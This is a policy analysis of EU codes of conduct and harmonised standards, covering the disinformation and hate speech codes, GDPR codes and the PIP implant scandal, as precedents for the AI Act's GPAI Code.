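In October 2024 the signatories asked the Commission and the board of national regulators to recognise the code under the DSA. Before the code was recognised, each platform company reconsidered its commitments, and the Commission published the new lists on 22 January 2025. Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* compared these lists with those from 2022.

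| Section of the code | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping fact-checkers | 73 | 26 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 105 | 47 | −55% |
| Helping researchers | 82 | 39 | −52% |
| Advertising money | 73 | 45 | −38% |
| Helping users | 110 | 74 | −33% |
| Fake accounts and manipulation | 47 | 42 | −11% |
| Running the code (three sections) | 365 | 313 | −14% |
| Total | 855 | 586 | −31% |

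The group counted each measure once per service, across 11 services belonging to four companies, so a measure that Google dropped for both Search and YouTube counts twice. The platform table in the group's later brief adds up to 845 and 581, also a fall of 31%. Twitter is missing from both years, so the figures understate what the code lost after 2022.

The total also counts every measure equally, whether it obliges a company to pay fact-checkers or to attend meetings, which makes it look better than it should. Companies kept most of their subscriptions to the measures on running the code, and these made up more than half of all subscriptions remaining in 2025. Subscriptions to the measures on disinformation itself fell 44%, from 490 to 273.

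The companies gave brief explanations. Google dropped every fact-checking measure for Search and YouTube, saying that fact-checking was not a "relevant, pertinent and practicable" way for them to reduce the risk of disinformation. It said users had other ways to check facts but did not list them. Microsoft's LinkedIn said fact-checking was out of proportion to its risk profile. Democracy Reporting International compared this with LinkedIn's own 2024 risk assessment, which rated election misinformation as likely, its severity as critical and the overall risk as high. The assessment also listed work with external fact-checkers among the ways LinkedIn was addressing that risk.

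TikTok and Google's advertising service withdrew from all the measures on political advertising because they had banned such advertising or were about to. That reasoning has some merit, but a ban works only if it is enforced, and political actors had evaded TikTok's ban during the Romanian elections shortly before the withdrawal. TikTok said it would still try to keep publishing enforcement figures.

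That left 26 subscriptions to fact-checking measures, all of them for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and none of them was secure. Meta said it would keep the chapter "under review" in light of changes such as Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections to each other's posts. TikTok would keep its promises only "on the condition that other signatories providing similar services do likewise". Fact-checking costs money and annoys some users, and TikTok didn't want to bear this alone. But Meta was the only similar company still subscribed, so if Meta left, TikTok could leave too without breaking its word. Any voluntary code for a handful of rivals runs this risk, and the GPAI Code has a similar membership.

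### Was it the law or the politics?

Timing can't separate the two explanations, because the events behind them happened at about the same time. On 7 January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the end of the company's fact-checking programme in the United States. A new US administration, which observers expected to oppose European platform rules, took office on 20 January. The companies' new lists, on which auditors would judge them once the code fell under the DSA, came out two days later.

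The pattern of the cuts fits the legal explanation fairly well. Meta made the most conspicuous political gesture but cut the least, 14% for Facebook and 15% for Instagram. Microsoft gave technical reasons and cut more than half for each of its three services. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" when it left several commitments to users, complaining that terms such as "media literacy" and "safe design practices" were too vague. Microsoft's advertising service dropped a measure allowing outside audits of its reports and a commitment to devote enough money and staff to the code. Neither has an obvious connection to American politics. Democracy Reporting International describes Meta's messaging apps, WhatsApp and Messenger, as outside the DSA's scope in principle. They cut only 9%, though they had few commitments to begin with.

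However, platforms made their deepest cuts to the fact-checking section, the subject of the political row. The hate speech code also fits poorly with the legal explanation. Platforms brought it under the DSA at the same time and on their own initiative, which Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice* called paradoxical. If they had simply wanted to avoid audits, they should have backed away from both codes. The comparison is imperfect, because hate speech is a crime in the EU and platforms have to deal with illegal posts whatever they sign, whereas most disinformation is legal, so the disinformation code asked for more that the law did not require.

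Some of the fall had more ordinary causes. Google was pulling out of political advertising in the EU because of a separate law due to apply from October 2025. It said the law made political advertisements too hard to identify reliably. TikTok had banned such advertisements years earlier and had been reporting most of the code's measures on them as irrelevant. Together these two cases account for 48 of the 269 lost subscriptions. All the platforms also abandoned a commitment to set up and fund an independent body to vet researchers who wanted sensitive data. The DSA was about to provide a binding procedure for vetting them, and the Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2025.

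So the prospect of the code becoming legally binding probably explains most of the size of the retreat, and politics helps explain why platforms retreated most from fact-checking. While the code was voluntary, a company could sign up to a measure, do little about it and face nothing worse than a poor assessment from academics. Under the DSA, the same neglect could lead to a negative audit, and the easiest way to avoid that was to withdraw the commitment. The fact-checkers' network describes this pattern, with platforms formally abandoning commitments they had ignored for years.

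Google fits this explanation less well. Botan and Meyer had rated its cooperation with fact-checkers "high", so it gave up something it had been doing comparatively well. It also removed a feature that displayed fact-checks in search results, though no audit required it to. It seems more likely that Google had changed its mind about fact-checking.

For the GPAI Code, the lesson is that how companies can choose their commitments matters as much as the law. Platforms could drop individual commitments from the disinformation code and remain signatories. Microsoft's advertising service, for example, is still a signatory, with 21 measures. AI companies sign the GPAI Code by chapter, so a company that dislikes one burdensome measure must accept it or leave the whole chapter, and leaving attracts attention.

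### What the audits have found so far

Since 1 July 2025, the largest platforms have had to pay an outside auditor to check every year whether they keep the code commitments they still subscribe to. After a negative finding, the platform has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations.

Audit results for the code are only now arriving. The code was first included in the third yearly round of audits, for 2025–2026, according to *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, a *Compact* article from the accounting firm KPMG. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) note that companies had published only some of that round's reports by 1 December 2026, and that the reports don't address whether the companies are keeping users safe. An audit of the code can establish at most that a company kept the commitments it chose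 to retain.

The first two rounds of audits, which covered the platforms' other duties under the DSA, give some idea of how strict the auditors will be. In the first round, 72% of their conclusions were positive and 11% negative. In the second, 79% were positive and 6% negative. The article in Compact, KPMG's magazine, describes this as a measurable improvement in compliance, but KPMG does some of the audits, so it is not a neutral judge of the results.

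Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, is much more critical. Three big firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. For the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, they mostly checked whether the company had a documented process and whether its paperwork was in order. Their industry group also advised auditors to withhold a conclusion in many cases where the Commission was already investigating the same matter. As a result, four platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, received no opinion on those risk duties in the first round.

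The exception was X, whose auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the advice and found that X had failed to assess basic risks, such as the influence of its recommendation system. X declined to carry out the recommendations, citing the Commission's unfinished investigation. It then hired another firm, BDO, which belonged to the industry group and withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating. Nothing in the DSA prevents this. FTI has remained strict since then, and in 2026 it rated the pornography site Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

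If auditors treat the disinformation code the same way, they will say the least about the platforms under the most suspicion. The Commission has been investigating Meta over disinformation campaigns since 2024 and X since 2023, though X is no longer a signatory to the code anyway.

One reason to expect better is that the code's measures are often more specific than the DSA's duties, which Democracy Reporting International argues makes them easier to audit. This is true of the numerical indicators, since an auditor can check how many people saw a media literacy tool. LinkedIn had a point about the other measures, because an auditor asked whether a design is "safe" has to invent a standard or accept the company's. The record so far suggests that most would do the latter.

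### The Commission's case for the code

The European Commission regards the code as a success more for its role in enforcing the DSA than for any fall in disinformation. The Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), published with the first reports since recognition, calls the code a "significant and meaningful benchmark" for whether a platform that follows it complies with the DSA. An EUbusiness summary of the official position adds that the commitments are valuable because a broad set of organisations agreed on them and built on the industry's best existing practice.

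This argument is reasonable. The DSA requires platforms to reduce systemic risks without specifying how, and the code's 128 measures are much more concrete. A platform that drops a measure can expect to have to show that it does something equally effective. On this view, the withdrawals matter less than they seem to, because the DSA duty still applies. Even critics see some value in the text. The fact-checkers' network considers it fit for purpose, and Democracy Reporting International says that its work with platforms under the code led the platforms to make timely decisions against disinformation.

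A benchmark only works if someone uses it. The Commission would have to ask Google what replaced fact-checking on YouTube, assess the answer and act if it was poor. EU DisinfoLab doubts that this will happen, and noted in July 2026 that the code had not come up at the latest meeting of the board of national regulators. The Commission hasn't abandoned the code, however. In October 2026 it invited a French group that works on climate information to sign (Torrente, 2026, *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*). Such signatories bring expertise, but they don't replace commitments from the companies that run the platforms.

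The best evidence that European rules changed what a platform did comes from Meta. It ended professional fact-checking in the United States in 2025 but kept it in the EU, where it says it works with 29 organisations in 23 languages. The company and its products are the same in both places, so the different rules are a likely reason. Botan goes further and argues that platforms keep these arrangements in Europe because they have to, and that the DSA is the main reason. If so, the DSA accounts for most of the effect. The code probably accounts for less, since Google and Microsoft could leave its whole fact-checking chapter and remain signatories.

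## Why could progress be measured under the hate speech code?

The hate speech code set a deadline that outsiders could check. In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to review most valid notices of illegal hate speech within 24 hours, and to remove posts where necessary. About once a year, outside organisations sent the companies notices and recorded how they responded. The share of notices reviewed within 24 hours rose from 40% in 2016 to 90% in 2019, then fell to 64% in 2022. Nobody could compile similar figures for the disinformation code, under which companies reported on themselves.

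The figures have serious flaws, but the Commission published enough detail for others to find them and sometimes to estimate how much they matter.

### The promise and the test

The original code was three pages long and had 12 commitments (Michalon, 2025, *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*). Many were standard, such as training staff and working with civil society. The 24-hour commitment on reviewing notices was the one anybody could measure. Under the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2016), companies would review notices against their own rules and, "where necessary", against national criminal laws on hate speech.

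Testing began that autumn with a method much like one the German organisation jugendschutz.net had used earlier in the year. For about six weeks, each participating organisation looks for posts that it considers illegal under national law. It typically reports a post as an ordinary user would, without identifying itself. If the company does nothing, it may report the post again through a channel for "trusted flaggers", groups that the platform recognises as experts. The organisation records how long the company took, whether the post came down and whether anyone replied.

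| Round | Test period | Organisations | Notices | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oct–Nov 2016 | 12 | 600 | 40% | 28.2% |
| 2 | Mar–May 2017 | 34 | 2,575 | 51.4% | 59.1% |
| 3 | Late 2017 | – | – | Over 81% | 70% |
| 4 | Late 2018 | 39 | – | 89% | 71.7% |
| 5 | Nov–Dec 2019 | 39 | 4,364 | 90.4% | 71% |
| 6 | Mar–Apr 2021 | 35 | 4,543 | 81% | 62.5% |
| 7 | Mar–May 2022 | 36 | 3,634 | 64.4% | 63.6% |

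Wahl's *Application of Code of Conduct Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online Positive* (2018) reported that the third round of testing was the first in which every company tested met the 24-hour target. Uptake was also high, with signatories holding 96% of the relevant European market by 2019, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech on line* (2019).

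The first round is a weak baseline because it was small and 44 of its 600 notices went to companies that had not signed the code. Without those, the removal rate would have been about 30%. The second round covered 24 countries instead of nine, and removal rates ranged from 17% in Spain to 95% in Hungary.

Even so, the early improvement looks real. Austria and Italy each had a single organisation that sent all the notices in both rounds. Removals rose from 11% to 76% in Austria and from 4% to 82% in Italy, according to the country figures in the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2017). The organisations may have picked easier cases the second time, but that is unlikely to explain such large increases.

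The later fall in the removal rate is less convincing. In the fifth round, one Lithuanian LGBT group sent 1,002 of the 4,364 notices, and companies removed 94% of the posts reported from Lithuania, according to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2020). The group sent only 260 notices in the sixth round, according to the Commission's 2021 report of the same title. When the group's notices are excluded from both rounds, the removal rate falls by roughly four percentage points instead of 8.5. More than half of the fall may therefore have come from the group sending fewer notices.

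The slowdown in reviewing is harder to dismiss. In 2022 Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube were all slower than the year before, and only TikTok was faster, according to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022). All five still met the target, because they had committed to review only a majority of notices in time. Keeping the same target made rounds easy to compare, but it also meant companies could become much slower and still meet their commitment.

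### What the test missed

The Commission told companies the general period of the tests but not the exact dates, which an official defended to Michalon as transparency. Companies could also spot an unusual burst of notices. One participant said that "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" during the test.

Some of the organisations therefore ran their own EU-funded tests at other times. In one project, companies nearly always removed a larger share of posts within 24 hours during the official rounds than outside them. A larger project monitored platforms continuously from January 2023, covering 1,700 to 7,200 cases per platform, and found that most companies fell well short of their 24-hour promise. These tests often covered different countries from the official rounds, and the groups running them wanted platforms to do more. But several separate projects reached similar results, so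 the official figures probably overstate the companies' usual performance.

An EU average also doesn't show how much platforms' handling of notices varied by country. In one unofficial test, platforms assessed 98% of notices from Estonia and Slovakia but only 2% of the 100 notices from Romania.

The Commission then cancelled the 2023 round of the official test and held none in 2024, so companies faced no official test while they were negotiating their new commitments. An official told Michalon that the reason was the code's revision, while one participant thought the Commission didn't want to put extra pressure on companies during the negotiations.

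A more basic limit is that the test measured how companies handled notices, not how much hate speech Europeans saw. The European Commission did cite one study of the amount of hate speech, in which a group of about 175 "haters" posted 60,000 hateful tweets in 2016 and 7,400 two years later. This is weak evidence because people picked when they are most active will usually be less active later, whatever the platform does.

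### The free-expression objection

The test did not count lawful posts that companies wrongly removed. Organisations reported only posts they believed to be illegal, so a company that deleted every reported post would have scored 100%.

Critics also objected to the arrangement itself. The legal scholar Aleksandra Kuczerawy, whose 2017 commentary Michalon cites, asked in her title whether the code was "an example of state interference by proxy". The worry is that a public authority presses companies to remove speech it could not easily ban itself, and that an employee rather than a court decides what to remove.

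According to EUbusiness, the Commission replied that the code was voluntary, gave governments no right to take down content and could not be used to make companies remove lawful speech. This only partly answers the criticism, because companies checked notices against their own rules first, and those rules may prohibit speech that the law allows. The published removal rates gave companies a reason to delete such posts, even though the code didn't force them to.

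The European Commission also took the results as a sign that reviewers were careful with protected speech. In the fifth round, companies removed 83.5% of posts calling for murder or violence against a group but only 57.8% of those using defamatory words or images. The difference suggests that reviewers distinguished between severe and milder cases, but it can't show how many of the removed posts were lawful.

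The Commission also treated the overall removal rate inconsistently. In 2019 it called a rate of just over 70% satisfactory because the line between illegal and protected speech is hard to draw. When the rate fell to 63.6%, the European Commission's *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022) presented the drop as unfortunate. If reviewers' caution explains why 30% of posts stay up, it might also explain why 36% do. A removal rate has no obviously correct value, so it is a much worse measure of progress than review time.

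Wrongful removals can be counted. Facebook received 1.1 million appeals over hate speech removals in the first quarter of 2019 and restored 130,000 posts. These are the company's own figures, and they leave out people who never appealed. A better test would include some clearly lawful posts in the notices and record how many of those posts the platforms removed.

### The 2025 revision and its first results

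The revised code became part of the DSA framework on 20 January 2025, with 12 services signed up. The seven largest now have a yearly outside audit of their commitments. The Commission and the board of national regulators asked signatories for some of the missing information, including how many people an illegal post reaches before it is removed and what part recommendation systems play, according to the European Commission's *The Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online +* (2025).

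Platforms still pass the central test if they review at least half of the notices within 24 hours. In November and December 2025, 41 organisations sent 3,356 notices from 24 countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission's assessment of Meta's compliance with code of conduct* (2026). Platforms removed 60.6% of the reported content, and *Online Hate Moderation* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that they reviewed 57.7% of notices promptly. It also describes a slight decline in removals since 2022, but the Commission warns that the method has changed too much for such comparisons.

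The International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH), which coordinated the exercise, published its own count by platform, based on more than 2,000 of the cases.

| Platform | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed after an ordinary notice | Removed after an expert notice | Replied to an ordinary notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 82% | 39% | 17% | 87% |
| TikTok | 77% | 62% | 67% | 82% |
| Facebook | 72% | 60% | 36% | 95% |
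| X | 55% | 53% | 53% | 59% |
| YouTube | 20% | 27% | – | 26% |

On these figures YouTube clearly broke its promise, but the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) concluded that the platforms had kept their commitment to review most notices in time. Every platform tested except X considered a significant share of the cases disputed or mistaken, and many of the mistakes apparently came from organisations using the wrong reporting channel.

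INACH (2026) found no sign of any assessment for 74% of its notices to YouTube. YouTube may have ignored them, rejected them as misdirected or reviewed them without telling anyone, and an outsider can't tell which. A promise to reply to notices within 24 hours, rather than just to review them, would have avoided much of this uncertainty.

Review speed can also be a misleading measure. In separate monitoring in 2025, the Slovak group digiQ found that TikTok took a median of half an hour to assess a notice but left up nearly 80% of the reported content, according to INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*. Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess notices from ordinary users.

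Appeals are another way to judge the quality of platforms' decisions. Appeals Centre Europe, which handles users' disputes with platforms, overturned 83% of TikTok's decisions to leave up potential hate speech and 58% of YouTube's (Euronews, 2026). These rates can't be applied to all decisions, because people mostly appeal the ones that look wrong. But they suggest that a platform can review a notice promptly and still make the wrong decision.

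### Which AI commitments could outsiders count?

The hate speech code shows that a company's promise can be measured only if an outsider can observe its start and end, and the test is repeated in the same way. Some commitments in the GPAI Code come close to meeting these conditions.

The delivery of Model Reports is the easiest duty to measure. A model's release date is usually public, and the AI Office knows when each report arrived. It could publish both dates and note whether the company used the extra 15 business days allowed for a full report. Because there are only a handful of signatories, it could cover every release instead of a sample, so companies couldn't prepare for a known test period. But outsiders depend on the AI Office to publish the delivery dates.

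Incident reporting is harder to measure, because the deadline runs from when the company learned that its model was involved, and normally only the company knows when that was. An outside group that discovers a serious incident could start the deadline itself by sending the company a dated account with the evidence, and a copy to the AI Office. The AI Office could then check whether the company reported the incident within the two to 15 days allowed. The company might deny that its model was involved, just as platforms dispute notices, but there would be a record of the disagreement. Serious incidents should also be rare, so a list of cases would be more useful than a percentage, though it would still miss incidents that nobody outside the company discovered.

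A test closer to the original might work for measuring independent evaluators' access. Qualified groups could apply to each signatory in the same way every year and record how long it took to answer, what access it gave and whether it charged them. They would also need to record the reasons for any refusals, since some would be legitimate.

This approach doesn't work for the most important question in the safety chapter, whether a model's risks are acceptable. Hate speech is defined in criminal law, yet Facebook still disagreed with the organisations on 15.5% of the posts they reported to it in 2022. Each AI company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the harms may be so rare that years without one prove little. A company could deliver every Model Report on time and badly misjudge the risks in all of them. To find such errors, someone with technical knowledge has to examine the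 company's reasoning and probably test the model.

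## Why have so few data protection codes been adopted?

Setting up a code under the GDPR takes a lot of work, and companies gain little by joining one. A trade association has to write the code, persuade a data protection authority to approve it and find an accredited body to check that members follow it. A company that joins gains one more piece of evidence that it complies with a law it already has to follow. More than eight years after the GDPR began to apply, authorities have approved only about 30 codes, three of which cover the whole EU.

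*The AI Act's GPAI Code* calls data protection codes perhaps the closest precedent for the GPAI Code. Their low uptake is the part of that precedent least likely to recur, because the GPAI Code avoids most of the obstacles to adoption, partly by having no outside monitor.

### From a draft to a working code

Articles 40 and 41 of the GDPR set out the procedure. An association that represents companies drafts a code and submits it to a national data protection authority. If the code covers one country, that authority can approve it alone. If it covers several, the authority must first send its draft decision to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and wait for its opinion. The Commission can then give the code general validity across the EU.

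National and EU-wide codes for private companies also need a monitoring body, as CNPD's *Luxembourgish accreditation requirements for a GDPR code of conduct monitoring body* (2022) explain. The body must satisfy the data protection authority that it is independent, knows the industry and has procedures for checking members and handling complaints. If it suspends or excludes a member, it must tell the authority why. If the body neglects its duties, the authority can fine it or withdraw its accreditation. The platform codes had nothing comparable while they were voluntary.

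An independent monitor doesn't have to be a separate organisation from the code's owner, though. For at least five codes, the monitor is the owner or part of it. SCOPE Europe, for example, owns and monitors the EU Cloud Code of Conduct, and a Spanish advertising association uses its own advertising jury as the monitor.

### What the register shows

The EDPB's *Codes of conduct*, a public register, lists at least 29 approved codes.

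| Where the code applies | Codes | Who they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Several EU countries | 3 | Cloud services, cloud infrastructure, clinical research contractors |
| Austria | 6 | Internet providers, electricity networks, insurance brokers, bookkeepers, direct marketers, job and social integration services |
| Italy | 4 | Business information, credit reporting, job agencies, telemarketing |
| Germany | 3 | Credit agencies, notaries, makers of water and heat meters |
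| Poland | 3 | Hospitals, small clinics, opinion research |
| Netherlands | 2 | Energy networks, IT companies |
| Portugal | 2 | A port authority, a group of municipalities |
| Spain | 2 | Advertising, clinical research |
| Belgium, Denmark, France, Luxembourg | 1 each | Notaries, parish councils, retailers, temporary-work agencies |

Spain probably has a third code, because *GDPR codes of conduct* (2026), a map by the French data protection authority CNIL, also shows one for insurers.

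The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) counted two EU-wide codes and six national ones. The national count was too low, since at least ten were in place by then, going by the dates in the EDPB register and in the Spanish authority's list, AEPD's *Register Code of Conduct*. Ten was still very few for a law that covers nearly every business in 30 countries.

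Some draft codes seem never to have been adopted. An early survey of national authorities by GDPR.pl, a Polish data protection website, found Latvian drafts for insurance, banking, personnel management and IT, but CNIL's map shows no Latvian codes. The map also doesn't show the EU-wide code that FEDMA, the European marketing federation, was developing five years ago (FEDMA, 2021).

Uptake depends on how many eligible companies join each code, which the number of codes doesn't measure. The register names each code's owner and usually its monitor, but not its members, and the Commission's discussion of codes gives no membership figures either. A code for Dutch energy networks might cover almost the whole industry, while one for Austrian bookkeepers might cover very few of them, but each would add one to the official count.

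Enforcement is just as hard to assess from these sources. Neither records how often monitoring bodies have suspended members, or whether any authority has reduced a fine because a company followed a code. Monitoring bodies already have to report suspensions to the authorities, which could easily publish the totals.

### How long approval takes

The GDPR had applied for three years before the first two EU-wide codes were approved. The EDPB adopted its opinions on them in May 2021, according to EFDPO's *EDPB adopts opinions on first transnational codes of conduct* (2021). The EU Cloud Code of Conduct, which the Belgian authority handled, covers cloud service providers in general. The French authority handled the other code, which comes from the trade association CISPE and covers companies that rent out the underlying computing infrastructure.

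Some of that delay came from the authorities' own preparations. The EDPB did not adopt its guidelines on codes until June 2019, and GDPR.pl suggested this was one reason few codes were approved early on. In April 2019, DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's association, complained in its *Response to public consultation on draft EDPB Guidelines on codes of conduct* (2019) that the few existing codes were all national and that this fragmented the market.

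The timeline of the third EU-wide code is better documented. EUCROF, a federation of companies that help run clinical trials, wrote the code for its industry. The French authority reviewed the draft and sent its proposed decision to the Board on 5 February 2024, according to EDPB (2024). The Board took five weeks to declare the file complete and gave its opinion in June. The French authority approved the code on 12 September 2024 but did not accredit the monitoring body until 29 January 2026, as the law firm Bird & Bird reports in *The EUCROF Code of Conduct for organisations involved in clinical research*. The code could not take effect before that accreditation, according to *Badania kliniczne*, a notice from the Polish authority, UODO.

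Almost two years passed after the French authority drafted its decision, and the wait for a monitor took up more than two thirds of that time. EUCROF chose to create an internal committee as its monitor. Codes that used an existing inspection company moved faster. EDPB's *Alliance du Commerce* (2026) records that the French authority approved the retailers' code on 12 February 2026 and accredited its monitor, AFNOR Certification, on 5 May. CISPE's first monitor, EY CertifyPoint, received its accreditation within about a month of the Board's opinion. These three cases suggest, though only weakly, that creating a monitor takes longer than hiring an existing company.

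CISPE now has three accredited monitors, and if members can choose among them, a lenient one may attract more business. X's change of auditor under the DSA shows how this can happen. CISPE also lets a provider that has only assessed itself appear in the code's public register as a "candidate" for up to 12 months, and a hurried customer could mistake that listing for proof of an independent check.

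### Do the usual explanations hold up?

The Commission's 2020 review of the GDPR called for practical tools, including codes, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2024). By 2024 businesses were telling the Commission that codes had major potential but were held back by slow approval, authorities that did not engage, and burdensome requirements such as the monitoring body. The Commission largely agreed and asked the authorities for clear timelines.

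These complaints come from interested parties. SRIW and SCOPE Europe also urged the Commission to review the approval and accreditation procedures, and SCOPE Europe would benefit from easier rules because it monitors codes. The complaints may still be right, but they are worth checking against the codes that exist.

The cost of a monitor is an obstacle, but industries have reduced it by sharing monitors. In Austria, a single company, Austrian Standards plus, monitors three of the six codes, for insurance brokers, bookkeepers and direct marketers. SCOPE Europe monitors the Dutch IT code as well as its own. Once a country has one accredited company with the right expertise, the next association can hire it. This may help explain why Austria has the most codes.

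Slow approval probably explains why so few codes are EU-wide. National codes don't have to go to the EDPB, and there are 26 of them, compared with three EU-wide codes. But slow approval doesn't explain why most countries have hardly any national codes. Businesses complained that some authorities did little to encourage them, which may be why.

The small legal reward looks like the bigger problem, because a company can get much of a code's practical benefit without joining. The codes are public, so it can adopt the useful parts of the one for its industry and skip the monitor's checks. It can also use standard contractual clauses, which are ready-made terms the Commission published in 2021 for companies that hand personal data to a contractor. These require no association, approval or monitor. The Commission reports that mainly smaller companies use them, while larger ones tend to prefer their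 own. Certification under the GDPR, which also has a slow and complex approval process, is still as rare as the codes.

Companies that follow a code also get little protection from fines, because authorities don't have to reduce fines for them. The law firm Pinsent Masons described lighter sanctions as a possible benefit of joining the Spanish clinical research code.

Even a guaranteed reduction in fines would be worth little to an ordinary company. By the 2024 review, authorities had imposed about 6,680 fines, while the GDPR covers millions of businesses. The fines totaled €4.2 billion, but Ireland and Luxembourg accounted for more than €3.5 billion of that. Elsewhere the average fine was roughly €100,000. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of such a fine each year, which is a high estimate, and that joining a code would cut the fine by a fifth. The expected saving is €200 a year, which would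 cover little of a monitor's fees.

This argument does not hold for the largest technology companies, which have faced very large fines and could afford a monitor. Yet CNIL's map shows no code approved by the Irish authority, which supervises many of them. A likely reason is that the companies and the authorities disagree about what the law allows. The Commission's review lists the legal basis for behavioural advertising on social media among the disputes that reached the EDPB. A code on that subject would have required either the authorities to accept practices they were penalising or the companies to give them up.

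The EU-wide codes that do exist may attract members because customers reward membership, even though the law doesn't. All three are for companies that handle data on behalf of other businesses. The GDPR requires these client businesses to choose contractors that offer sufficient guarantees, and a contractor can help show that it does by following an approved code. A cloud provider can therefore use its membership to win contracts. A retailer gains less from joining a code, because few shoppers would choose a shop on that basis.

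The drug companies' federation, EFPIA, is a partial exception. It has submitted an EU-wide code on clinical trials and drug safety to the Belgian authority, hoping to get the GDPR interpreted consistently across countries. For companies that work in many countries, that consistency can be the main reason to want a code.

### Why the GPAI Code has different incentives

Most of these obstacles disappear when a regulator organises the code. The AI Office convened the drafters of the GPAI Code, so no association had to persuade AI companies to pay for the drafting. The Commission and the member states then assessed the code within about three weeks of publication. EUCROF, by contrast, waited seven months for approval after the French authority had drafted its decision.

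The number of companies also matters. A regulator that oversees millions of businesses will never look at most of them, so a promise of fewer questions is worth little to each. The AI Office has only a handful of providers of the most capable models to supervise, and any of them can expect its attention. The easier treatment the Commission has promised signatories is therefore worth much more than the GDPR's vague credit for adherence. The Commission is also the only supervisor, so a company that satisfies it doesn't have to worry that a national authority will read the code differently.

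The GPAI Code also avoids the kind of dispute that may have kept the big platforms from writing GDPR codes. AI companies and regulators might never have agreed on how much risk is acceptable. The code instead lets each signatory set its own criteria, which made it easier to sign but also harder to enforce.

The GPAI Code's lack of a monitoring body involves a similar trade-off. Signing costs companies less because they don't have to set up or pay for one, but the AI Office has to check compliance itself.

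Cost would be a poor reason to leave the AI code without a monitor. One expert body could monitor every signatory of the safety chapter, much as Austrian Standards plus serves three industries, and its fees would be trivial for companies that spend billions of euros on computing. AI companies could object more convincingly on security grounds, because a monitor would need access to unreleased models and details of their safeguards, and each additional organisation with that access is another target for thieves. The legislators would also have to decide who chooses and pays the monitor. If each company chose and paid its own, the AI code could gain the strength of the GDPR's monitoring but repeat the weakness of CISPE's arrangement.

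## Have harmonised standards and private inspectors kept products safe?

Manufacturers gain much more from following a harmonised standard than companies do from joining a GDPR code. Authorities presume that a product made to the standard is legal, and its maker can sell it throughout the EU, so most manufacturers use the standards. The system has clearly helped trade, but evidence that it has kept people safe is harder to find. In its best-known failure, a private inspector spent more than a decade approving PIP, a French company whose faulty breast implants affected about 400,000 women.

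### From the law to the CE mark

The EU has used the same basic procedure since 1985:

1. Legislators write essential requirements into a law, for example that a medical device must not endanger patients.
2. The Commission requests a standard from CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, the three European standards bodies. It can't send the request to anyone else.
3. A committee of experts, many of them from industry, drafts the standard, invites comments and puts it to a vote.
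4. The Commission checks the standard against its request and the law. It can cite the standard in the Official Journal, cite it with restrictions or refuse, but it can't rewrite it.
5. The manufacturer follows the standard, declares that its product conforms and attaches the CE mark. If the product is risky, a notified body has to check first.

Notified bodies get their name because a member state notifies the Commission that they are competent. *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, by Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, explains that most are private companies and that the manufacturer hires one under an ordinary contract. Manufacturers may prove that they comply with the law without following a harmonised standard, but in practice most follow one.

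The single market now relies on more than 3,600 harmonised standards, according to the European Commission (2025). The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) concludes that the EU has achieved its aim of removing conflicting national standards, so manufacturers no longer have to adapt their products to each country's rules. Industry pays most of the cost of standardisation. The standards bodies estimate that companies spend more than €900 million a year on experts' time for national, European and international standards, while the EU contributes about €18 million, according to the European Commission's *REFIT Scoreboard*.

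These are achievements in trade. The Commission evaluated the system on matters such as speed, participation and cost, not on accidents, and the injuries that a standard prevents are hard to count. A seller willing to ignore the law can also ignore the standard. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the Commission lists a lack of product compliance among the ten worst barriers to the single market, and that unsafe goods ordered online from outside the EU are a particular concern.

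### How PIP deceived its inspector

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) started business in France in 1991 and sold silicone breast implants around the world. Around 2000 its managers decided to save money by filling some implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone that the safety standards required. They did this at random, so a woman could find out what was in her implants only by having them removed. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, PIP kept its purchases of industrial silicone out of its books and forged invoices so that it seemed to be buying the expected amount of medical silicone.

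PIP's notified body was the German certification company TÜV Rheinland. Under the EU's medical devices directive, TÜV had to inspect PIP's quality system (its written procedures for making implants properly), keep checking that PIP followed it, and examine the design file. TÜV carried out eight assessments between 1998 and 2008 and approved PIP each time. It announced every visit in advance and never physically examined an implant. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* counts 13 inspections from October 1997 to January 2010 and reports that TÜV never found a breach of the rules.

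The French health regulator received information about possible problems in 2009, inspected PIP in March 2010 and uncovered the fraud. By then PIP had sold nearly a million implants. Le Quotidien du Médecin puts the number of victims at 400,000, mainly in Latin America, while DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017) puts it at about 300,000. The French health ministry advised affected women to have the implants removed as a precaution (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). More than 18,000 of the roughly 30,000 women affected in France did so, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*.

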